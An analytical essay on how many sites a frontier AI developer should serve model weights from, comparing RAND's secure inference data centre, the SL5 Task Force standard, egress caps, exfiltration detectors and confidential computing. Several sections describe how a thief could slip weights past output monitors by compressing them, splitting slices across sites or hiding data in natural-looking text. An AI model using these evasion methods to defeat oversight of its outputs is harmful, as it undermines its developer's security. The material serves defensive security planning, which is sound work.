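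Local processing also requires more spare machines. A customer who won't let data leave the country can't use a site in a neighboring country during an outage. Each country then needs two sites to survive the loss of one, so fifteen countries would need 30 sites, with half the machines at each site spare. In the earlier example with 1,000 replicas, a country with 0.2% of the demand would need only two replicas for normal use, but both of its sites would need full protection.

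Local hosting may not give these customers the protection they are paying for. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. A hospital that wants to keep its records from those authorities gains little from using a data center in Germany if an American company runs it. The hospital would need a German operator, and the developer would then have to trust another company with the model's weights.

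Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that many countries' privacy and data sovereignty laws will require companies to run some workloads domestically, so they expect AI companies to build networks as wide as those of the older cloud providers. But the requirement would cover only some workloads. If only a tenth of customers insist on local processing, a developer can serve the rest from three sites, and must then decide whether serving that tenth justifies putting a copy of its best model in each of their countries.

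### Export rules that have pulled both ways

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule required a license to send much of the world the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries got easier terms. Shah and Feldman note that the rule also set safeguards for the data centers, such as keeping weights on servers separate from other companies' data.

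The rule covered where the weights were kept and who guarded them, so a developer could have complied with it while keeping them at forty sites. But each site would have added compliance costs, which would have favored using fewer sites. Customers abroad could still have used a model hosted in the United States, because answering their questions doesn't export the weights.

The rule restricted where American companies could put their models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Shah and Feldman call the rule "effectively dead". The same month, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In July he ordered the Commerce Department to help American companies export "full-stack" packages of chips, data centers, models and applications.

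A full-stack export doesn't have to include the weights of a developer's best model. The partner country could run a smaller model in its own data center and send harder questions elsewhere. But its government may not accept that if it wanted the data center so that it could stop depending on foreign ones.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. This action determined whether Anthropic could offer the models at all, whereas the earlier diffusion rule would have governed where the weights could go.

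Anthropic's customers would have lost access for those 19 days whether the weights were at three sites or forty. An American company has to obey the Commerce Department wherever its machines are, so a replica in Frankfurt would have stopped serving too. Governments that rely on American models now have a reason to want more than a local replica.

### The argument over sites abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the fullest case for building overseas. They argue that the United States can't supply the world's AI computing alone, because its grid has grown slowly and local opposition to data centers is spreading. Legislators in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed blocking new data centers. They add that allies could contribute energy, such as Canadian hydropower or Australian solar power, and that voters might resent data centers less if several countries hosted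 them.

This is a case for more computing in more countries, but it doesn't require putting the best weights in all of them. Electricity is also not so scarce in the United States that serving has to move abroad. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) says the figure counts signed contracts. Not all of that capacity will be running soon, but a third of 10 gigawatts would cover a great deal of serving.

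Building abroad is also usually slower. The Carnegie paper estimates that a large data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Of the ten countries it studied, only the United Arab Emirates was faster than the United States, at 22 months. The paper estimates that an Emirati data center would be worth 3.5% more over its lifetime than an American one before counting the war with Iran, but 1.7% less if the war delayed construction by six months and raised costs. A developer that keeps its serving in the United States for security therefore gives up little money, unless local opposition delays the American site by a year.

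Brookings, in a project funded by Google's charitable arm, weighs the need for capacity against four risks: theft of the weights, host-country laws, long-term dependence and physical attack. A host government may be able to force a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies have such laws. Brookings considers the risks greatest at sites that develop new models, including those that run inference for research.

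Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that allied governments would benefit from hosting AI data centers, because a host country can tax the centers, regulate them and bargain with their owners. Even a single-digit share of the world's supply would give a country leverage, they write, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Brookings warns that a host could use the same leverage against the United States in a dispute. A host that can shut down one of three serving sites has much more leverage over the developer than a host that can shut down one of forty, so the choice of country matters more when there are only a few sites.

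The objectors don't rule out foreign sites. Shah and Feldman want the United States to support secure data center hubs abroad that American companies could use, and Brookings writes that none of its four risks necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable. A few large, dedicated sites in allied countries would be consistent with both papers and with most of Carnegie's argument. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's report of talks about a South Korean data center that might become such a site. It would be larger than any in Epoch AI's ranking, but neither side has confirmed the talks.

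Such a site would satisfy a government that wants jobs, tax revenue and local processing. It would do less for a government that fears losing access, as Anthropic's customers did in June, because the developer could still switch the model off. That government would want a copy of the weights that it could keep running without the developer's consent, but a developer that handed one over would give up control of the model. The copy would also become less useful over time because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, a local version falls behind without the developer's updates.

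## Proposals to serve from a few secure sites

Two or three very large campuses could supply all the computing Anthropic now needs to serve its models, but moving the weights into fewer ordinary buildings wouldn't by itself keep out a state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4 in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal groups but not states.

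RAND and an industry task force have each proposed a design that aims for SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale. RAND's design is a building used only to serve models, and the task force's is a draft standard for a developer's entire internal network. Neither group had a worldwide consumer service in mind, so a developer would have to change either design to run one.

### RAND's secure inference data center

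In August 2026, RAND published its design for what it calls a secure inference data center (SIDC). The building only runs finished models, so it needs none of the tools researchers use to train or alter them. RAND wants it to protect the weights, algorithms and users' data from both theft and tampering.

The design divides the building's systems into strictly separate partitions connected by data diodes, so that breaking into one partition doesn't give an attacker the rest. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Typically, one end of a fiber has a light source and the other has only a sensor, so even an attacker who controls the computers on both sides can't reverse the flow. Ordinary connections carry traffic both ways, because the receiver confirms what has arrived and requests whatever is missing. A diode's receiver can't do this, so the sender has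 to send data more than once or add error-correcting data.

RAND also wants formal verification of the most sensitive components, including the protocols that carry messages between partitions. This means proving mathematically that a component follows its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Proofs become much harder as programs grow, which is a good reason to keep features minimal and purpose-built, as RAND insists. Proofs also cover only what the specification covers, so a gate proven to let out only well-formed text would still let out weights disguised as well-formed text.

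A request to a building made from these parts would probably follow a path like this:

1. The user's request reaches an outer machine that holds no weights. The machine puts the request into a fixed format and sends it through an inbound diode.
2. Inside, a small verified program checks the format, discards anything that doesn't fit, and hands the rest to the machines running the model.
3. The model writes its answer. Another small program checks the answer's format and length and releases it through an outbound diode.
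4. An outer machine matches the answer to the user who is waiting for it.

An attacker who sends a malicious request can't pull data back along the same link. All outgoing data must pass through the outbound diode, so the operator can monitor one narrow exit instead of thousands of two-way connections.

A new model could arrive on an encrypted drive, since a 1-terabyte model fits on a single one. The staff would check the developer's signature, copy the weights in, and keep or destroy the drive so that no data leaves on it.

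*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes how a team reached very similar choices. Steve Comer works at RAND, so the slides may well record earlier work on the same design. The team started with the losses an operator couldn't accept and left the list of possible attacks for later. It then mapped every step a data center performs and removed the unnecessary ones. The resulting design was a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people inside. It would run only intermittently, for users who could tolerate delay. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, a developer can't reach SL5 by upgrading three of its cloud partners' existing sites.

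The restrictions that make the building unsuitable for general use are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency has a known group of users who already work on closed networks and can often wait for an answer. A consumer service has strangers connecting at all hours, and its engineers change the software constantly. (Emergency response is an odder fit if the site really runs only intermittently. It makes more sense for planning, or as a trustworthy fallback when other systems are under attack, than for minute-by-minute decisions.)

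An SIDC does little to prevent theft of a model's weights if the developer also serves the model from forty ordinary data centers, because a thief can target one of those instead. The SIDC still keeps an agency's questions private and protects the agency's copy of the model from tampering.

RAND regards the technology as proven, but this seems to apply to the parts rather than a working building, since it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. IFP, an American think tank, has published a plan for building secure sites with government money. Small pilot sites would serve models but not train them. They would test the security technology and run sensitive work for government clients. They could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was critical to protect. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of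 dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them. IFP doubts that companies will build such sites without government help, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them.

### The task force's weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project of the Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank. It began in March 2025, and its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, came out a year later. The project's technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center companies. The standard's acknowledgments include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who replied to Habryka about cloud partners, OpenAI's security chief, and a former head of cybersecurity at the US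 National Security Agency. The people acknowledged do not necessarily endorse everything in the standard.

The task force wants developers to have the option of adopting SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to, but it isn't asking them to adopt it now. This first version therefore covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, warns that, on the current path, SL5 will probably come only after AI can automate AI research.

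Thiergart and colleagues built their whole design around that expectation. They have in mind a developer whose models do much of its research, and whose best model is worth more inside the company than it earns from customers. Most of the people and programs using the model are then the developer's own.

They work on what the standard calls the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centers and an office in a city such as San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines. It also contains weight enclaves, smaller closed areas for the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference. A researcher in the office can send the model a question and read the answer, but can't write and run code inside the enclave. All code has to pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs there. Experiments designed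 by the model run elsewhere on the network, in a confined environment away from the weights.

Each enclave is in a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but can't connect them directly, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each one. Anything too large to send at that rate, such as a full set of weights, has to travel on encrypted physical media.

The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Their double-door entrances admit one person at a time, wireless devices are banned, and at least two cleared people are present whenever anyone is inside. Metal shielding around the racks stops spies from picking up the machines' electromagnetic emissions. Each encrypted line leaving a facility passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

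Letting an office onto the network is a concession to how AI companies work. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a data center in the desert. She also thought government clearances were too slow for the industry, which employs many people who aren't American citizens. Under the standard, companies do their own vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that can ever be good enough without the government's help.

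It is also unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices on it. If nobody can, the plan can't include the office in San Francisco. Two other open questions are whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether a company's certification of its own building is good evidence that the building is secure.

The number of sites also depends on whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which is still an open question. A developer might fit enclaves into parts of many data centers if a shielded rack inside a secure room is enough, but if each enclave needs a separate building, the cost would keep the number small.

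### How the two designs compare

| | RAND's secure inference data center | The task force's weight enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | One-way links into and out of a building that only serves models | No outside connections; staff use the model from a larger closed network |
| Number of sites | Each building can work alone, so a developer could build one or several | Several enclaves allowed, each in one facility, with no direct network link between them |
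| Updates | Fixed software | New code after testing and signing; experimental code runs outside the enclaves |
| Commercial use | Government work, emergencies and pilots | The developer's own research, with no public access |
| Readiness | Buildable now, according to RAND, but needs a prototype | Target of 2028 or 2029; current chips fall short |

Neither design sets a maximum number of sites. A developer would end up with few because each site is expensive and needs staff who are hard to find.

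RAND's building is better for serving outside users, while the task force's network is better for a developer that keeps changing its software. A commercial service has to do both. The designs could be combined by using RAND's one-way links to carry requests into an enclave that otherwise follows the task force's rules, but this would connect the enclave to the public, which the standard prohibits.

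The proposals may differ in readiness because they protect the weights differently, though both groups are defending against the same attackers. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that keep the weights secret even from someone who has taken over the server or physically attacked the chip. RAND may rely more on keeping people and network traffic away from the chips, which it could do with existing parts.

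### A service with 100 million daily users

Suppose a developer has 100 million users a day and releases a new 1-terabyte model every two months. Each user makes ten requests a day, with 1,000 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each answer. The model generates 500 billion tokens a day, or an average of 5.8 million a second. Demand in busy hours would be close to the 10 million a second in the earlier example, so 1,000 replicas should be enough.

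These are light users, whose prompts and answers come to 1.5 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests on to many AI providers, handles roughly 25 trillion a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The developer would need many more machines if its customers ran agents that reread long files at every step.

Several of the SL5 requirements would cost this developer money without stopping the service:

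- **Buildings.** A thousand servers draw about 20 megawatts with cooling. At Parekh's $50 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $1 billion to build, or $1.5 billion for three sites that can survive the loss of one. Even if the security measures doubled the price, which is a guess, the total would be $3 billion. IFP's tens of billions are for full-scale facilities, and an ordinary gigawatt campus already costs that much.
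- **One-way links.** The prompts amount to 4 terabytes a day, or about 370 megabits a second. A good home fiber connection can carry more than that, so text wouldn't need exotic diodes. Video would need faster ones.
- **New models.** Six releases a year at three sites means 18 deliveries of an encrypted drive. Even with armed couriers, this is a trivial expense.
- **Repairs.** If 10% of the servers fail each year and nobody may go in to fix them, the developer can install about 1,110 at the start of the year and let the broken ones sit.

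The cost of screening requests is harder to estimate. Under the standard, the developer treats anything from outside, including prompts, as a possible attack on the model and holds it in a separate area until automated checks clear it. People then review whatever the checks flag. If the checks flag one request in a thousand, or a million a day, the developer needs about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts and spending a minute on each request. The standard lets the developer review a sample instead, and reviewing one in a hundred flagged requests would take 21 people. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection isn't robust against sophisticated attackers, so a state could probably get past the screening.

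Fixed software delays updates, and the length of the delay depends on what changes. A new model with the same architecture is mostly a new file of numbers, so the verified programs at the diodes don't need to change, but a new architecture needs new serving code. If testing and approving that code takes six weeks after a model is ready, the secure sites will be serving the previous model about 70% of the time. The developer settles the architecture early, so it can avoid most of this delay by starting the review while the model is still in training. It can't plan ahead for urgent repairs or the small speed improvements that engineers make every week, and customers would have to go without some of these.

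Other requirements are incompatible with the service. The task force's network has no public connections, so a customer's phone can't reach the model. An intermittent site of the kind Comer and Young describe would take requests but answer them late. If it processed them once an hour, the average user would wait half an hour before the model started. At that rate, an agent that needed 200 steps, each depending on the last, would take more than eight days.

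The simplest outbound cap also fails here, because it works when the answers are much smaller than the weights, and this developer sends out about 2 terabytes of answers a day, twice the size of the model. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a developer in this position needs other controls.

The standard also conflicts with the business of the developer in the example, which earns its money by selling its model's outputs. The standard includes those outputs among the things to protect, because a competitor could use them to train an imitation.

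A developer can pay for the guards, shielded rooms, signed code and couriers, but the service needs a fast channel to the public that is open all day. The developer could build three sites with nearly everything in the standard and add that channel, with diodes and verified programs at either end. The sites wouldn't meet the task force's standard, but they would be much harder to steal from than an ordinary cloud region, particularly for a thief who planned to bribe a technician or walk out with a disk.

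### Opening more sites as a model ages

A developer could also serve each new model from three secure sites at first and copy it to the other 37 later, when a thief would gain less by stealing it. Copying a 1-terabyte model to a new site at 10 gigabits a second takes under 15 minutes, so the developer can freely choose when to do it.

Starting with a few sites has a benefit besides making theft harder. Developers keep learning what a model can do after they release it. If a model proves more dangerous than expected while only three sites have its weights, the developer can decide not to send them to any more. IFP's emergency facilities would serve the same purpose, but if the weights had already spent weeks at forty ordinary sites, they could have been stolen before the move.

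How much protection this gives depends on how long the model stays ahead of those that anyone can download. Call this lead *L* months, and suppose the developer keeps the model at the secure sites for the first *w* of them. If a thief's gain from the weights falls in a straight line from its full value at release to nothing after *L* months, the share of the total value that falls within the protected period is

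$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{w}{L}\right)^2.$$

If the lead is six months and wide release comes after two, the share is 56%, even though the weights are protected for only a third of the lead. Waiting four months raises the share to 89%. Most of the benefit comes early because the weights are worth most then.

The weakness is that a thief can wait for the wide release. On that day the weights still have two-thirds of their original value, and the number of sites holding them rises from three to forty. With a new model every two months, the developer always has its newest at the secure sites and the previous two everywhere else. A thief can therefore always find a model two to four months old at the worst-guarded of the forty sites. For a criminal group or a small weapons program, such a model may be nearly as good as the latest.

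The developer could close this gap by waiting the full six months, until public models have caught up. The distant sites would then always be three releases behind. Customers who insist on having their data processed in their own country would be limited to those older models, and some would switch to a competitor with a newer model in a local data center. Demand also tends to be highest just after a release, when the secure sites would have to serve all of it.

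A straight-line decline describes a model's commercial value better than its dangers. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after its developer has released a better one. The danger from a theft goes away only when the thief could get the same help from a public model. A developer worried about misuse should decide when to open more sites by testing what public models can do, rather than by following its own release schedule.

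The widely served model also needs different weights from the one kept at a few sites. If Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos 5 at three sites but served Fable 5, which has the same weights, from forty, it would have had to guard forty sites from the first day.

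## Egress limits and encrypted weights at many sites

A developer with forty sites might not need to close any of them if a thief who got into one still couldn't take the weights. Two defenses are meant to prevent such a theft. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a site in a given time, which slows a thief because the weights are a large file. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, so even the company that owns the machines can't read them. If either defense works well enough and costs less than closing sites, the fourth premise of the case for few sites fails.

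### How long the weights take to leave

Model weights that take up 2 terabytes contain 16 trillion bits. A thief could send them out over a connection of 1 gigabit a second in 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take 18.5 days, and a security team would have much longer to notice it.

The defender doesn't need to know how the thief got in. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, explain Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, then nobody has stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. (This holds for the network. A disk in someone's pocket doesn't pass through the cap.)

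An egress limit has to leave room for customers' answers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes a second. At that rate, it sends 2 terabytes of ordinary text in 5.8 days, which is as much data as the weights. If the developer sets the cap below that rate, customers lose part of their answers.

Spreading the service over many sites helps because the developer can cap each site's egress much more tightly. If forty equal sites share the work, each sends only 100 kilobytes a second, and at that rate one site would take about 231 days to send 2 terabytes. If three sites share it, one would take 17 days.

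A thief who controls several sites can undo the benefit of per-site caps by taking a different slice of the weights from each. Copying all the weights would take 23 days through ten sites and 5.8 days through all forty, the same as if there were only one site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. The caps are therefore useful against someone who has broken into one building, but much less so against someone who exploits a flaw in software that every site runs.

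The thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND points out that a model still works fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and that part of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous on its own. It advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could compress weights much further than operators normally do, which could shorten a theft from months to days.

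The table uses RAND's tenfold discount and assumes that the thief uses all the egress the cap allows. The last column also assumes that the developer compresses its customers' text to a twentieth of its size and lowers the cap to match.

| Sites the thief controls | 2 terabytes, plain text | Effective size of 200 gigabytes, plain text | 200 gigabytes, compressed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of forty | 231 days | 23 days | 463 days |
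| One of three | 17 days | 1.7 days | 35 days |
| All of them | 5.8 days | 14 hours | 12 days |

A real thief would probably be slower, because customers would complain if their answers stopped arriving. To avoid that, the thief would have to hide data inside real answers or use whatever part of the cap those answers leave unused.

An egress cap high enough for peak traffic may leave a thief a lot of spare capacity at other times. Xia and colleagues found that chat traffic within a single region varied over the day by a factor of 2.9 or more. If a site's busiest hour is three times its average, a cap set for that hour lets a thief finish copying the weights in 77 days instead of 231. The developer can remove much of this spare capacity by capping the daily total as well as the speed. The cap must also leave room for outages, when the other sites take over a failed site's customers. If one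 of three sites fails, traffic at each remaining site rises by half, but if one of forty fails, it rises by less than 3%.

The LessWrong post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, three times as much as the service in the example. A commenter on the post put output at 1 to 10 terabytes per data center per day, which is roughly the size of a frontier model's weights. If that is right, an attacker could copy a large developer's weights out of a single site in about a day under a cap based on uncompressed output, or sooner if the attacker shrank the weights first.

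### Making the cap tighter

Some data doesn't have to leave. The customer already has the prompt, and many services show only a summary of a model's hidden reasoning, or none of it. The developer can compress the data that does leave.

Language models can compress text well because they predict it, and predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Rinberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. They gave the sender and the receiver the same small model, fine-tuned for the topic of the conversation, and sent only the information needed to correct its predictions. Storing text as a list of token numbers already takes about half the space of plain text, and this method reduced that list to about a tenth of its size. The result is roughly 0.2 bytes per token, a twentieth of the 4 bytes in the example.

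The developer then has to run the small model outside the capped area to turn the data back into text, so it must be a model whose theft the developer could accept. The copies inside and outside the area must also make exactly the same predictions, because tiny numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. Rinberg and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

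Another experiment used a much tighter limit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted a problem and then asked the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Only the ten answers, or 10 bits, had to leave the protected system. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

Much of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On a set of Python tasks, it fixed 38% of the problems when Opus answered its questions and 36% when it answered them itself. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little. A customer who pays for Opus would notice the difference, so the method is better suited to a model too dangerous to serve in any other way. Rinberg and colleagues suggest layering limits this way, with the strictest on the most capable models.

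Another approach is to check whether the text leaving a site came from the model. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a second model to flag text that looks unlikely. The filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, because the developer can let a limited amount of flagged text through. If that limit were 100 megabytes a day, sending out 2 terabytes of weights as flagged text would take 20,000 days.

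Thieves can, however, hide data in natural-looking text, and Rinberg and colleagues (2025) tested a way to limit this. A model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A checker that knows the seed can run the same model on the same prompt and see whether it produces the same answer. Small numerical differences between runs mean that an honest model could sometimes have picked one of a few other tokens, and a thief can hide information only in those choices. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.5% of the original. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a site that sends a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

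Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it because the checker can process the whole answer at once. But the checker needs the weights too, so a developer that puts one at every site has another forty machines or groups of machines to protect. The developer could instead send the conversations to checkers at a few secure sites, but it would get the results later and would have to send customers' data abroad.

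The newest version of this idea reduces the problem of false alarms, which a system making millions of checks will eventually raise. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that a developer can apply after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. It quickly detected crude attempts on four models, but some careful attempts that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for at least 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the million-token service would take about 20 months to leak even 200 gigabytes, and the model would be well out of date by then. But a thief could still send out a small secret, such as a password or an encryption key, almost immediately.

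Egress limits are less effective for models that produce pictures and video. One 1-megabyte picture contains as much data as 250,000 tokens of text, and a thousand people watching video at 5 megabits a second together receive 2 terabytes in 53 minutes. Karvonen suggests using weaker models to compress and restore images and sound. A developer could also have the protected model write a description of a picture and let a less valuable model elsewhere draw it. Neither method would work well for a model that has to produce live video itself.

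### Whether developers should use egress limits

RAND's 2024 study reports a "heated debate" among its experts over limiting output. Some thought it was an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it was ineffective and impossible to implement without severely harming legitimate use.

On these figures, each side could be right about a different system. A researcher running experiments on the weights may need very little output. RAND's example for SL3 is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. A consumer service can send that yearly total in 15 minutes.

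At SL3, RAND suggests limiting the data sent out by some of the systems on which staff run their own code to 1% of the size of the weights per year, but it doesn't require a cap for ordinary customers' text. At SL4, the cap covers every continuous connection, and hardware has to enforce it, for example through cables that can't carry more. RAND gives 5% a year as a possible figure. For a 2-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, which the million-token service, running from one site, would send out in seven hours. If the developer spread the service over forty sites and compressed the text twentyfold, each site would send out about 8% of the weights' size in a year, which is close to RAND's figure. With three sites, it would be about 105%. RAND allows several protected setups with a copy each, so this part of its standard is easier to meet with more sites.

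Anthropic already uses egress limits. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. To apply them, the company had already had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed. It also saw the limits as practice for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

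As of February 2026, Anthropic still claimed only that its egress limits made a large theft slower and easier to detect. It didn't publish the limits or say how long it would take to copy its weights out under them, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would have hours or months to respond.

It is also unclear whether the limits apply at partners' sites. The 2025 document lists controls that outside companies hosting the models must match, such as access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders, but it doesn't mention egress limits. The list may be incomplete, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic later said that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment. Even if the limits apply there, a cloud company owns the network equipment that enforces them, so its senior staff could raise the cap.

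### How encrypted weights reach the chip

Confidential computing deals more directly with an untrustworthy host. It relies on a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory other programs, including the operating system, can't read. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to look inside.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, is the fullest public description of how to serve a model this way. In its design, the weights reach the chip as follows.

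1. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to a site. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because it is useless without the key.
2. **Measurement.** A server at the site starts a small program in the enclave that will load and run the model. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this program and of the software beneath it. If anyone has changed the code, the fingerprint changes too.
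3. **Attestation.** The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a newly made public key. Anything encrypted with that public key can be read only inside this enclave.
4. **Key release.** The enclave sends the statement to a key store, a separate system that holds the key to the weights. The key store checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If both are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
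5. **Decryption.** The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. Its only contact with the outside is a fixed channel that carries requests in and answers out.

The accelerator is a separate device from the main processor, which makes the weights harder to protect. In the stronger arrangement, the accelerator has its own protected area and receives the weights encrypted. In the weaker one, the enclave on the main processor controls an ordinary accelerator, and the weights travel between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the weaker arrangement isn't fully secure.

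For a developer with forty sites, attestation also helps with operators who are slow to install fixes. The developer can remove a flawed version of the software from the approved list, and machines that restart with that version will not get the key. If the developer forgets to remove it, an intruder can start the old version and use the known flaw to read the weights.

### Who has to be trusted instead

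If Claude ran in an enclave, a Google technician who logged in to the server could see encrypted data, restart the machine or disconnect it, but couldn't copy the weights with an administrator's ordinary tools. That would remove much of the basis for the dispute over whether cloud staff count as insiders, but Anthropic would then have to trust the chip maker and whoever holds the keys.

The chip maker designs the protected area and installs the secret that signs attestations. If someone steals that secret, or the design has a flaw, a fake enclave can pass for a real one. The developer also depends on the program inside the enclave, which can read everything there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect the program's source code and build it separately to confirm that the results are identical. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the computer that builds the program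 could insert code to leak the weights at every site at once.

The key store can go in three places:

- **In the cloud company's own key service.** This is the most convenient, but the company could bypass its own rules and use the key. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also edit the rules to let in another machine.
- **On a machine the developer controls.** The cloud company then can't change the rules. The developer has to build a secure key store, check attestations correctly and protect the connection to every site.
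- **Inside the enclave itself.** The key never leaves the protected hardware. RAND requires this for SL4 and SL5, but it is hard to build because many enclaves can't store anything permanently.

If Anthropic encrypted Claude's weights at an Amazon site but left the key in Amazon's key service, it would still rely on Amazon. The encryption would protect the weights from a burglar who stole a disk and probably from an ordinary technician, but it might not protect them from someone acting on orders from Amazon's leadership.

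A key store that serves all forty sites also creates a new shared risk, because anyone who takes control of it can get the weights from whichever site is easiest to reach. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key store offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This suits a small service better than a large one, because with a thousand replicas, some server will often be restarting and need the key store online.

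Egress limits do little to prevent the theft of encryption keys. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so it fits under any cap that lets the model's answers out. A thief could quietly copy the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and take the key months later. The developer should therefore also limit copying of the encrypted file, and replace the key if anyone may have taken it, although a new key doesn't protect copies already stolen.

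### Which accelerators support it and what it costs

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, has a protected area of its own. Microsoft and Google rent out machines that use it, but the first of these had only one H100 each, and a 1-terabyte model needs more than ten. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave out of their design the links between accelerators, which every frontier model depends on. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption on those links. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin system would protect a whole rack of 72 accelerators.

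Private AI Compute, a service Google announced in November 2025, runs Gemini in a protected environment on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs. It aims to keep users' data private from Google itself. This differs from hiding another company's weights from Google, since Google designs the chips, runs the data centers and owns Gemini.

Amazon uses the Nitro System, a set of chips and software that gives its staff no way to log in to customers' machines. Amazon commits to this in its terms of service, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. Amazon's enclaves run on the main processor. In 2024 Amazon said it planned to extend an encrypted path from them to its Trainium2 accelerators and to NVIDIA's Blackwell.

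Anthropic runs Claude on chips from all three companies, so it would need a separate arrangement for each kind of chip. Until every kind had strong protection, a thief could target a site with the weakest protection.

The protection seems to slow models only slightly. In 2024 the company Phala tested language models of up to 70 billion parameters on an H100 and found that it usually reduced speed by less than 7%. Nearly all the slowdown came from encrypting data moving to and from the accelerator, so it approached zero for larger models and longer texts, where the chip spends more of its time calculating. Loading a model slows down more, because the whole file has to pass through the encrypted channel. Phala's test didn't measure the slowdown when a trillion-parameter model is split across many chips that constantly exchange data.

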